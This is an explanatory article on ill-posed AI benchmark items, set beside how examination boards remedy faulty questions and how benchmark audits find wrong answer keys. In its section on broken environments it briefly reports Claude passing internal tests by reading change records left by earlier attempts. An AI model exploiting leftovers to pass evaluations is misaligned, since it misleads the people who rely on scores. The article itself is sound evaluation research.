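# How AI evaluations treat faulty and ambiguous test items

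## What is an ill-posed test item, and what can be done with one?

Developers and outside evaluators measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a procedure for deciding whether each response is correct. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it passes. Companies, researchers and governments use these scores to compare models and judge what they can do. Many benchmarks contain faulty items, where the answer on file is wrong, the question leaves out something the test-taker needs, or the scoring program rejects correct work. An item is ill-posed if a fault or ambiguity in the item, its answer key or its environment prevents its scoring from showing whether the test-taker has the ability being tested.

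One ill-posed item is pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. It comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors. A user had complained that pylint's diagram-drawing tool ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The model's task is to make the hints appear in the diagrams. The tests, which the model never sees, begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`. The programmer who originally fixed the problem chose that name, and the task description does not mention it. Many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error before the tests check any diagrams, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the audit that found the case.

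Another item in the set, sympy-18199, concerns a function in a Python algebra library that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p. The task description reports only that the function omits the solution zero when a is a multiple of p. But the original programmer fixed two other problems at the same time, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed on the other two.

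### How an item produces a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, defines a test item as an individual question or problem in an evaluation. An item's answer key is what a response must match or satisfy. The key for a multiple-choice question is a letter, or sometimes several. The key for an essay may be a rubric, which is a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. The key for a programming task is usually a set of hidden tests.

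A grader then compares the response with the key. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code that match text, a test suite, or another AI model (a model grader). When the test-taker is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions with software tools, the grader often checks the result of those actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight and is judged by whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

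In SWE-bench Verified, the key consists of two sets of tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the fix, which shows that it has broken nothing else. The model receives the bug report and the code, writes a change, and passes the item only if every test succeeds, so a single unfair test can cause a correct answer to fail.

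A false fail is a correct response that the grader scores as wrong, and a false pass is a wrong response that it scores as correct. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, made a similar distinction when a team of physicists reviewed the failures of AI models on six physics benchmarks. They attributed each failure to the model, the grader, or the question and its reference solution. Only the failures attributed to the model are evidence about its ability in physics.

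### Kinds of fault

| Fault | What has gone wrong | Usual scoring error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key gives an incorrect answer | False fails, plus false passes for anyone who makes the same mistake |
| No right answer | Every available option is incorrect | False passes, by luck or memory |
| Several right answers | The key accepts only one of several defensible answers | False fails |
| Missing information | The item omits something on which the key depends | Mostly false fails |
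| Over-strict tests or grader | The grader demands a detail that the task does not | False fails |
| Tests that check too little | Incomplete or incorrect work satisfies the tests | False passes |
| Broken environment | Software versions, memory limits or leftover files interfere | Either |

A wrong key marks correct answers wrong and can mark wrong answers correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning in language models, found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam. One listed three sampling methods with the first two in the wrong order, so a test-taker who knew the methods failed the item and one who confused the first two passed. These false passes may not be random. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced wrong keys that benchmark builders had copied from older benchmarks into newer ones. They also found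 a reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) that matched the suspect keys 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. The model may have seen the keys in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the response data were not enough to tell which.

A multiple-choice item can lose its correct option by accident. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, et al., 2025) describes a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the software that scanned the exam apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three, which left no correct option. Some questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, lost theirs when someone cut the options from five to four. Even with no correct option, a model that guesses among four will match the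 answer key about a quarter of the time.

Other items have more than one right answer. Some of MMLU's clinical questions ask for the "second most common" cause of a condition, which can depend on the country and the year. Agent tasks can have the same problem. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

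Challenge 44 in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, leaves out information needed to answer it. The task is to find the lowest energy of a standard model of magnetism, to three decimal places, but the challenge never gives the formula for the energy. Physicists use two conventions for the quantities in that formula, and the quantities are half as large in one as in the other. The formula multiplies two of these quantities together, so the two answers differ by a factor of four. An AI model can do all the physics correctly and still fail because it used a different convention from the answer key.

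Missing information can also produce a pass that means little. In another SWE-bench Verified item, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Code that includes the parameter is correct, so this is not a false pass, but the item is still ill-posed because success depends on having seen the right document beforehand.

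Unclear wording is a related problem, and its effects are harder to predict. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a prompt in heavy slang that asks for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The item is meant to test whether a model will write a demeaning stereotype of a woman. Truong and colleagues found that models did better if they missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird, so a model can pass the item and appear careful because it misunderstood the prompt.

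Over-strict graders often reject correct answers because of their format. On a physics question about the tension in a rope, a grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference solution, √6P/18. An arithmetic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Anthropic describes a different problem in tasks built by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The instructions asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions received lower marks than models that ignored the stated goal.

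Tests that check too little are easier to miss because people have little reason to complain about a pass. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of software used in some SWE-bench Verified tasks reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. Some of these were false passes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and had poor style, which the benchmark was not designed to measure. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so they were applying a stricter, or at least noisier, standard than whether a fix works.

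The environment a test runs in can unfairly lower or raise a model's score. A test may fail because the machine runs a different version of Python or runs out of memory. Files left over from an earlier attempt can instead help the model pass. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous attempts.

The categories overlap, and the choice of label can suggest a remedy. OpenAI first described items like sympy-18199 as having "wide" tests, which check for more than the task description specifies. OpenAI's later audit of a different benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, calls the same category "underspecified prompts". Both labels describe the same mismatch, but "wide tests" suggests deleting tests, while "underspecified prompts" suggests adding to the task description.

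### What an evaluator can do

Voiding an item removes it from the score for every test-taker. The evaluator assumes that the item has nothing useful left in it and that the remaining items still represent the subject. Ansari and colleagues voided flawed questions on four of their six benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which they cut from 202 questions to 116. After a cut that large, the second assumption is worth checking, since ambiguous questions may be more common in some topics than in others.

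Relabeling an item means changing its answer key, or accepting additional answers, and rescoring every response. This takes little work because evaluators can reuse the existing responses. It assumes that the item as worded has a right answer and that the evaluator now knows it. *Beyond Accuracy* relabeled its two exam questions before the analysis began.

Repair means rewriting the item or its tests, and it requires running the test-takers again. The physicists added the missing formula to challenge 44. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of scientific programming, adds tests where the existing ones accept bad fixes and deletes tests that require the code to be written one way. Repair assumes that the new version measures the same ability the old one was supposed to measure. Ansari and colleagues tried to ensure this by changing only what was needed to give each question a unique answer,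 but they repaired 29 of the 50 questions on one benchmark and caution that scores from before and after may not be strictly comparable.

An evaluator can also credit everyone, giving each test-taker the mark whatever they answered. Nobody then loses a mark because of the ill-posed item, but those who would have failed a sound version gain one they didn't earn. This makes most sense if the evaluator thinks it is worse to deny a deserved mark than to award an undeserved one.

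Forcing means keeping the item and scoring it right or wrong under the original key. This happens by default when nobody has checked the items. Choosing it deliberately assumes that bad items are rare, or that they hurt all models about equally and so don't affect comparisons. The METR tasks with the misstated threshold are a counterexample to the second assumption, because the fault penalized the models that followed instructions.

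When a grader abstains, it gives no verdict on a single response, and the evaluator reports coverage, the share of responses that did get a verdict. Anthropic advises telling a model grader to return "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. A grader without that option is also under forcing, because it must pick pass or fail even when it is unsure. An evaluator who leaves the unscored responses out of the score assumes that they would have passed at about the same rate as the rest.

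### Errors and ambiguities

Which of these remedies is available depends largely on whether the item contains an error or an ambiguity. The sampling-methods question had one right answer but its key gave another, and checking the original exam materials was enough to correct the error. Challenge 44 was ambiguous. Both energies were correct answers to the question as written, so no check could have singled out one as the right answer. The physicists repaired the item by choosing a convention, but they could instead have relabeled it to accept either energy.

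More information cannot resolve some ambiguities. Land and Bikel describe "subjective" items that have no stable best answer, such as those where the test-taker must pick the better of two responses of nearly equal quality. They think such items may be tolerable as training data, where the noise averages out over many examples, but make poor benchmark items, because in a benchmark each label counts as the truth.

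An item can leave something unstated without being ambiguous. Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as a fault only if the answer depended on it and a reader could not infer it unambiguously from the question. OpenAI likewise distinguished underspecification from the ordinary vagueness that a programmer can resolve by looking at nearby code. Some items that look unfair are sound but hard. One physics question, about a material in which electrons hop from site to site, explicitly allows the hopping rate to be zero. A model overlooked that case in all four attempts and got the answer wrong each time.

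Anthropic's practical test is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether a response passes, and should be able to pass the task themselves. This standard is demanding for research-level material, where the second expert may be hard to find.

### One bad item in ten

The same answers can get different scores depending on how the evaluator treats an ill-posed item. Suppose a test has ten items, one of them ill-posed, and a model passes six of the nine sound items and fails the ill-posed one. Under forcing, the model scores 6 out of 10, or 60%. If the evaluator voids the item, the model scores 6 out of 9, or 67%. If the evaluator gives everyone credit for the item, the model scores 7 out of 10, or 70%.

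Relabeling would give 60% or 70%, depending on whether the model's answer matches the corrected key. Repair could also give either score, but the model would first have to answer the new version. Voiding gives 67% because it in effect assumes that the model would have done as well on a sound version of the bad item as on the other nine, where it averaged two thirds of a mark. Adding that to the six marks it earned gives 6⅔ out of 10.

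Voiding the bad item lowers a model's score instead if the item produced a false pass. For example, a second model might pass five of the nine sound items and also the bad one. Forcing gives it 60%, the same as the first model. Voiding gives it 56%, and crediting everyone gives it 60%.

On a longer test, a single bad item hardly changes the score. If a model passes 60 of 99 sound items and fails the one bad item, it scores between 60% and 61% under any of the three treatments. But if ten of the hundred items are bad, and the model fails all ten while passing 60 of the other 90, the scores are again 60%, 67% and 70%.

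## How do examination boards treat a faulty question?

School and professional examinations contain faulty questions too, and examination boards must decide how to mark each one before they issue results. Someone can miss a university place or a promotion by a few marks, so boards have often had to explain these decisions in public.

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, several competing boards set the GCSE exams that pupils usually take at 16 and the AS and A levels that follow. In summer 2011 their papers contained twelve known errors. Ofqual's *Inquiry into Examination Errors Summer 2011* (2011), the final report of an investigation by the exam regulators, lists the remedy for each. Six of the cases show the range of remedies.

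| Paper and board | Fault | Marks affected | Candidates | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS business studies (AQA) | The question left out a profit figure needed for the calculation | 3 of 80 | 41,612 | Void the question and scale up the other marks |
| AS biology (Edexcel) | None of the multiple-choice options was correct | 1 of 80 | 15,784 | Void the question |
| AS geography (AQA) | A diagram gave 0.5 for a velocity instead of 0.05 | 4 of 50 | 19,615 | Give everyone full marks |
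| A2 physics (OCR) | The question mixed centimeters and meters | 2 of 100 | 7,690 | Accept answers based on either unit |
| AS decision mathematics (OCR) | The question asked for proofs of two incorrect expressions | 8 of 72 | 6,473 | Credit the most accurate attempt, even if crossed out |
| GCSE mathematics (AQA) | Some copies contained questions from the March paper | 51 of 66 | Up to 1,386 of 31,659 | Set separate grade boundaries for those copies |

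Ofqual, England's regulator, oversaw these decisions and concluded that "a single approach would not have secured fair outcomes".

In 2018, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the boards, described their usual procedure. A board first checks whether the faulty question can still contribute usefully to the assessment. It may compare candidates' results on that question with results on similar questions in the same paper or earlier ones. It then chooses the fairest remedy, such as dropping the question or changing the mark scheme. The board must also tell the regulators which options it had, what the statistics showed and what it did.

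### Removing the question or giving everyone the marks

Voiding a question and giving everyone full marks for it rank the candidates in the same order, because either way their answers to that question don't count. The scores differ slightly. AQA voided its three-mark business question and scaled up the remaining 77 marks to 80. A candidate with 60 of the 77 marks would get 62.3, and one with 30 would get 31.2. If AQA had given everyone the three marks instead, they would have got 63 and 33.

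Crediting everyone is therefore more generous, especially to weaker candidates. A board that sets its grade boundaries after marking can cancel most of the difference by making them slightly higher. Boards do not always distinguish between the two remedies in their announcements. The Independent reported that AQA would "discount" a faulty chemistry question, which turned out to mean giving every student both marks.

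Both remedies disadvantage candidates who answered correctly. This mattered little in the business paper, since nobody had the figure needed to calculate the answer. A GCSE physics paper was a harder case because its faulty question could be answered. AQA had told schools in advance that the exam would not cover circuits, then set a nine-mark question on them. It gave everyone all nine marks, according to Schools Week's *AQA apologises over GCSE physics advance info error*. This protected pupils who had trusted the announcement and skipped the topic, but pupils who knew about circuits anyway lost a lead of up to nine marks.

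Suto and Ireland (2021), in *Principles for Minimizing Errors in Examination Papers and Other Educational Assessment Instruments*, argue that giving all students full marks, or no marks, for a faulty question is too crude a remedy, because one student may lose time and composure over an error that another never notices.

### Four questions in a police exam

The conflict is sharpest in an exam with a fixed pass mark. In October 2017, British police officers seeking promotion to inspector took a 140-question exam with a pass mark of 65%, or 91 correct answers. Many complained about errors and obscure questions. The exam covered the Trial of Lunatics Act 1883, the removal of builders' skips, and a law that Parliament had repealed. The College of Policing, which was responsible for the exam, removed four questions as unsuitable, and 39 more officers passed. But Hearty (2018), in *Thirty-nine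 more pass inspectors' exam after removal of questions*, reported complaints that some officers had failed despite answering more questions correctly than others who passed.

According to Hearty, officers passed if they scored 65% on either the full 140 questions or the 136 left after four were removed. That meant at least 91 correct answers out of 140, or 89 out of 136. An officer who got 86 of the 136 right, plus all four removed questions, would fail both ways despite having 90 correct answers. A colleague who got 89 of the 136 right and none of the removed four would pass with 89.

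Whether this is unfair depends on what was wrong with the four questions. If they were irrelevant to an inspector's work or had no right answer, getting them "right" shows nothing, and the colleague did better on the remaining questions. If they were only obscure, the officer who failed had learned some police law that the colleague had not, and has a stronger complaint.

The either-or rule has another weakness, which the complaints did not mention. The College wanted nobody who had passed on the full exam to fail because of the removal, so an officer who got 87 of the 136 remaining questions and all four removed ones right has 91 in total and passes. An officer who got 88 of the 136 and none of the removed four right fails under both ways of scoring, despite doing better on the questions the College considered suitable.

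Hearty also describes the decision as giving the four marks to all candidates, which would be a different rule. Both of these officers would then pass, since anyone with 87 of the 136 suitable questions right would reach the pass mark of 91. Everyone who had originally passed would still pass, because scoring 91 out of 140 requires at least 87 of the 136. But the standard on the suitable questions would fall from 65% to 64%. Paul Connor, a lecturer who writes police exam manuals, defended giving everyone the marks and said the College was following its own precedent.

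### Accepting a second answer

A board can sometimes keep the question and change the answer key. When OCR's physics question mixed centimeters and meters, examiners also accepted answers 100 times larger than the intended one. The question still distinguished candidates who could do the physics from those who could not, whichever unit they used. This worked well because the error led to a second answer that examiners could recognize.

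Pearson, which runs the Edexcel board, did something similar with a 2018 business question that asked pupils to choose two correct answers out of five, although only one was correct. The Independent's *GCSE results 2018* (2018) reported that Pearson gave both marks to everyone who had chosen the correct one. Pupils who knew the answer kept their advantage. A pupil who guessed had a 40% chance of including the correct option, and so would get 0.8 marks on average, the same as on a sound version with two correct answers worth one mark each.

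Written answers give examiners more information than multiple-choice answers do. After several errors in its 2024 exams, Tasmania's examination authority, TASC, removed some questions and on others gave marks for different responses, depending on how each student had understood the question. TASC advises students who suspect an error to tell the supervisor and move on. If time is short, it advises them to explain how they have interpreted the question and answer it on that basis.

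The error in OCR's decision mathematics paper was harder to remedy. No candidate could prove the two incorrect expressions, so examiners had no second answer to accept. They gave credit for the most accurate attempt and marked crossed-out work even where the candidate had replaced it, since a candidate might have reached the right expression, seen that it did not match the one on the page, and crossed it out. Candidates who noticed the problem early and wrote nothing had no attempt to credit.

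### Reserve questions in Spain

In Spain, annulling questions is a normal step in marking. Under rules published in the official gazette in August (BOE, 2026), candidates for specialist training in medicine, nursing and other health professions will take the next national exam on January 23, 2027, answering 200 multiple-choice questions and 10 reserve questions. The health ministry must publish a provisional answer key within five working days, and candidates then have three working days to object. For each profession, or group of professions, a committee of seven decides which questions to annul, which answers to change, and which reserve questions will replace the annulled ones. The ministry scores the exam only after the committees have made these decisions.

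Under its policy, *Errors in Question Papers*, the Welsh board WJEC instead confirms the specific remedy after examiners have marked all the scripts, when it can see what effect the error had. The board can then fit the remedy to the harm, but it has to choose a rule when it already knows the results, a problem that AI evaluators share.

Reserve questions keep the exam at its full length, but they can change a candidate's score considerably. The Spanish exam awards three points for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for a blank. A candidate who answered the annulled question correctly and its replacement incorrectly loses four points, while one who did the reverse gains four. Since nobody knows in advance which reserve questions will count, candidates have to spend time on all ten, and those who run out of time before reaching them get nothing for a replacement.

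Such changes can decide who passes. In May 2026, after candidates objected, the tribunal for a family medicine recruitment exam annulled questions and replaced them with reserve questions. The pass mark was 50, and the lowest passing score was 51.875, according to the results attached to the tribunal's decision, INGESA's *Resolución del Tribunal Calificador para las pruebas selectivas*. Replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowered a score by just over a point on that exam, so two such replacements would have failed that candidate.

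INGESA, the health agency that ran the exam, applied the decision to everyone. The tribunal annulled the same questions for staff seeking internal promotion, who had taken the same exam with the questions in a different order, even though none of them had objected.

Spanish candidates can also request a particular remedy. The Ministerio de Sanidad's *Formulario de alegaciones a la plantilla provisional de respuestas correctas*, a form for another medical exam, has them state whether they want the ministry to annul the question or change its answer. A candidate who chose a defensible alternative gains more from a new answer key, while one who chose an indefensible answer can benefit only from annulment.

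### Adjusting for difficulty

Removing a question makes a test easier or harder, depending on the question. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, and the board voids five of them. A 60% pass mark would then require 57 correct answers out of 95. If the five questions were hard, a candidate exactly at the old pass mark might have correctly answered only one of them and 59 of the others, so 57 is too lenient. If the five were easy, the same candidate might have correctly answered four of them and 56 of the others, so 57 is too strict.

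Equating adjusts scores statistically for differences in difficulty between versions of a test, so that the same reported score means the same level of ability. In this example, it would set the new pass mark at 59 in one case and 56 in the other. British boards can make a similar adjustment when they set grade boundaries. AQA's misprinted mathematics papers were in effect a different version of the exam, and the board used predicted grades to find boundaries of an equivalent standard for the candidates who received them.

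Some exam bodies build the adjustment into the scoring. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, Enem, has used item response theory since 2009, as an official history, gov.br's *Enem 2023*, records. The theory treats the chance of a correct answer as a function of the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. In its simplest version, the chance that a person of ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

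P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. To score a candidate, the exam body finds the value of *a* at which the chances for all the questions add up to the number the candidate got right. If it voids a question, it leaves that question out of both the sum and the count. A candidate who loses a correct answer to an easy question loses little, because the model already gave that answer a high chance. Losing a correct answer to a hard question usually lowers the estimate more.

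In 2025, Brazil's education ministry annulled three Enem questions after a student showed nearly identical ones on YouTube days before the exam, according to O Popular's *Veja gabarito oficial do Enem 2025* (2025). The questions had leaked and were not faulty, but removing faulty questions creates the same scoring problem. With item response theory, the exam body could estimate ability from the 87 remaining science and mathematics questions and report it on the usual scale.

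Equating corrects for difficulty but cannot replace the topic that the removed question covered, and an estimate from fewer questions is usually less precise. It also relies on good estimates of how difficult the remaining questions are. If a faulty question upset candidates so much that they did badly on the next three, those three will look harder than they are.

### Time lost to an error

A rule that treats all candidates alike cannot make up for the time that some of them lost on a faulty question. One candidate may spend ten minutes on an impossible question and leave the last page of the exam blank, while another skips the question and finishes early. If the board gives both of them the question's three marks, the first candidate still loses the marks on the last page.

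Boards try to prevent some of this by announcing corrections during the exam. Under the University of Cambridge's *Managing corrections in examination papers* (2023), invigilators tell students about a correction as soon as possible, and the university may add a little time at the end to make up for the interruption. Students who have already attempted the question should not replace it with another. In online exams without invigilators, the university circulates no corrections because it cannot be sure every student would see them.

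Announcements can also delay an exam. During a two-hour GCSE computer science exam, one school twice had to wait for Pearson to email a correction, once with a 20-minute pause, according to Schools Week's *Exam board apologises for GCSE computer science exam errors*. Pearson said afterward that candidates could have completed both tasks without the corrections.

The alternative is to look for the individual candidates whom the error harmed. In 2011 AQA used item response theory to find candidates who did markedly worse on the questions after an error than on those before it, and examiners then read their scripts. Schools could also apply for special consideration for particular candidates. Suto and Ireland argue that even the most sophisticated statistical methods cannot show how an error affected a particular person. AQA's method would miss some affected candidates, because one who was badly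 delayed may still answer the next few questions well. It could also pick out unaffected candidates who did worse late in the exam because of tiredness or a weak topic.

Ofqual did not include a resit among the remedies it listed. A resit would let everyone start again, but the board would need a new paper of equal difficulty, and candidates would have had extra weeks to study. Resits are more common when something prevents people from taking the exam. After a shooting in Rio de Janeiro on the second day of Enem 2025, the education minister announced a new date for candidates at one nearby school (Itabira Online, 2025).

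### Flaws that boards leave in place

British boards report few errors. JCQ counted errors in 40 of 3,233 papers in 2017. For 2019, *What do we mean by question paper error?* (Rushton, Vitello and Suto, 2021) gives 56 errors in 6,304 papers, while Suto and Ireland give a total of 71 that also covers other assessment materials. The counts depend on what people report as an error. Rushton and colleagues interviewed 36 staff at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which sets exams, and found no single accepted definition. Some staff treated ambiguous wording as an error, while others called similar problems "issues" with how the question was written.

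Researchers who look for poorly written questions find far more of them. *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (Downing, 2005) examined four basic science exams taken by first-year and second-year medical students. Three raters, who did not know how students had performed, marked a question as flawed if it broke at least one standard rule for writing multiple-choice questions. The share of flawed questions ranged from 36% to 65% across the exams. A question can break such a rule and still have a single correct answer, so many of these were probably not ill-posed. But flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound questions that tested the same thing.

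Downing then scored the two groups of questions separately. Across the four exams, 53% of students passed on the sound questions and 47% on the flawed ones. The gap between the pass rates ranged from −1 to 35 percentage points, with a median of 3.5. If that range and median describe the four exams, the three smaller gaps average 2 points, and a single exam accounts for much of the overall effect. The flaws had little effect on the reliability (consistency) of the scores, so a board that checks only reliability could miss them.

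Tarrant and Ware (2008), in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement*, found that flawed questions helped students near the pass mark and hurt the best students. They studied ten nursing exams at a university in Hong Kong, where 47.3% of the questions were flawed, and compared each student's result on the whole exam with their result on the sound questions alone. The pass rate was 94.3% on the whole exam and 90.6% on the sound questions, while the share of students scoring 80% or more was 14.5% on the whole exam and 20.9% on the sound questions.

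If the university had voided every flawed question, 31 fewer students would have passed and 53 more would have reached 80%. Tarrant and Ware conclude that the flaws penalized high achievers more than borderline students. This may be because some flaws give away the answer, which helps students who are guessing, while others create doubt in students who know the subject well. The two studies made different comparisons, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But they do mean that an evaluator who knows only that a test has flaws cannot predict which test-takers will gain from removing them.

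### When the test-taker is an AI model

Examination boards face two constraints that AI evaluators do not. A candidate normally takes an exam only once and has a right to fair treatment.

An AI evaluator can repair a faulty item and run the model again, as Ansari and colleagues did with their physics questions. A student would have had some practice from struggling with the faulty version, but a model normally starts each run afresh, so the earlier attempt makes no difference unless the item has since entered its training data. Evaluators also usually run each item separately, so a confusing question cannot use up the time for the next one. Within a single long agent task, however, a misleading instruction can waste much of the model's budget. Rerunning also costs money. If the developer has withdrawn the model, rerunning is impossible, and the evaluator has only the old responses to work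 with, much like an examination board.

The difference in fairness affects which remedies make sense. Cambridge's policy starts from the principle that an error should not disadvantage any student, and the College of Policing counted whichever of two scores let an officer pass. Such rules deliberately allow mistakes in the candidate's favor because mistakes in the other direction would harm the candidate. A model has no career to lose and no claim to the benefit of the doubt. The people who rely on its score do have a claim, such as a company choosing a model or a government judging whether one is dangerous. They need an accurate score, and one that is too high can mislead them as badly as one that is too low.

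In the earlier example of a test with 90 sound items and 10 bad ones, an evaluator might give every model the higher of its scores with and without the bad items. A model that failed all the bad items would then get 67%, its score with those items voided. A model that passed 50 sound items and all 10 bad ones would get 60%, its score on the full test. Both scores would be inflated, and they would be based on different sets of items. Giving every model credit for the bad items would also inflate scores.

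People other than the candidates also rely on exam results. Patients depend on the exam that selects their doctors, and the officer who complained about the inspectors' exam also pointed out that the College had promised to maintain the standard required to pass. Boards have to balance the interests of those who rely on the results against the candidates' interests, and they can collect answers only once.

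Developers, unlike their models, can reasonably ask for equal treatment when a benchmark ranks their products. INGESA's decision on the internal candidates is a useful precedent. An evaluator who voids an item after one developer complains should void it for every model, including those whose developers didn't notice the fault or had no reason to mention it.

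## How are faulty benchmark items found, and how far can the audits be trusted?

Candidates and schools often report errors in examination papers, but an AI model usually just answers a faulty question, so evaluators have to look for the faults themselves. Experts can review every item again, but a large benchmark has thousands. Many evaluators therefore pick out suspicious items automatically, for example by comparing the answers of many models or having AI agents run the tests, and ask experts to judge only those.

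### Expert review

Ansari and colleagues had a reviewer from the relevant subfield check each physics question and its reference solution. If both were sound, the reviewer then judged the model's answer, accepting any form equivalent to the correct answer. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, reviewers blamed the model for only 4 of 152 failures.

Checking the question before reading the answer is a useful precaution, because a persuasive answer may lead a reviewer to interpret the question to fit it. On CritPt, the reviewers did not have the official solutions and had to derive their own. This took more work, but mistakes in the official solutions could not influence them.

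The share of failures that reviewers trace to faulty items varies widely between benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), cleaned a group of older benchmarks and checked every remaining error by hand. Faulty items caused 93% of the apparent errors on one benchmark and none on two others.

The main obstacle to finding faulty items is cost. MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. In *Fantastic Bugs*, Truong and colleagues call a full manual review of such a benchmark prohibitively expensive. Gema and colleagues had experts review part of MMLU for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). Some of the faults were copying errors, where the original source gave the answer as B and MMLU gave it as C. Other researchers have since used the corrected set, MMLU-Redux, to test cheaper ways of finding errors.

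### Strong models that agree against the key

One way to reduce the amount of expert review is to run several strong models on a multiple-choice benchmark and flag the questions where they all choose the same option and it differs from the answer key. Experts then check only the flagged questions.

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. In their preprint of December 1, 2026, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 69 questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong on all 63 that the researchers could resolve, and six remain unresolved. One question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer was that both fall.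 The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the buyer's extra spending offsets the fall in net exports.

The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. Automatically replacing the key with the models' answer would therefore have corrected 61 keys and left two still wrong.

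Unanimity also missed most of the errors that experts already knew about. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among these questions, but all 12 models agreed on a different option from the original key in only 34 cases. In each of the other 51, at least one model chose the wrong key or the models split between other options. A looser rule would catch some of the splits. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) flagged medical questions that all 12 of its models had missed and at least eight had answered with the same option. That rule still misses any wrong key that at least one model chose.

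Evaluators also can't expect 63 out of 63 on harder benchmarks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the models unanimously oppose 40% of those keys, as they did with the MMLU-Redux corrections, which gives eight correct flags. If the questions are easy, the models might all make the same mistake on 0.1% of the 980 sound ones, adding about one false flag. If the questions are hard and that rate is 5%, there are 49 false flags, and only about one flag in seven points to a wrong key.

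Models often make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. Randomly shuffling the questions, which breaks any link between the models' errors, lowered this to 26% or 27%. All three models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 134 questions, or 8.9% of the benchmark, and the paper calls these only candidates for review. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such shared errors to training on overlapping text with similar objectives.

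Agreement is even less reliable on difficult medical questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight candidate answers to a question agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three medical benchmarks and 79% of the time on a harder one. Both this study and the MMStar comparison count an answer as wrong if it differs from the key, so some of these shared errors may be due to faulty items.

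*Unanimously Wrong* also tried to separate sound agreement from shared error. It searched for evidence against each unanimous answer, then asked the question again with that evidence included. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases and correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. An auditor could use these changes to decide which questions to check first, but about three quarters or more of the wrong answers did not change.

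### Items that strong models fail and weak ones pass

Unanimity ignores how capable each model is. If a key is right, better models should match it more often. If it is wrong, better models may match it less often, because they increasingly choose the true answer. Land and Bikel built a detector on this idea in May 2026, using a fuller version of the item response theory that Brazil uses to score its school-leaving exam. The chance that a model of ability *a* matches the key on an item of difficulty *b* is

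P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(s(b − a))).

Here *c* is the floor, the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, which is about a quarter if it guesses among four options. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model's answer matches the key, and *s* sets how sharply the chance of a match changes with ability. When *c* is 0 and both *d* and *s* are 1, the formula reduces to the simple one for exam candidates. A sound item should have a ceiling near 1. A ceiling near 0 suggests a wrong key, but an ambiguous or extremely hard item can also have a low ceiling.

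Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They set aside items with tied or unanimous answers, which are of little use to the formula. They then estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better. With those abilities fixed, they fitted the curve to each of 19,164 items twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. They flagged the 874 items whose answers the zero ceiling fitted better, and ranked them by how much better it fitted.

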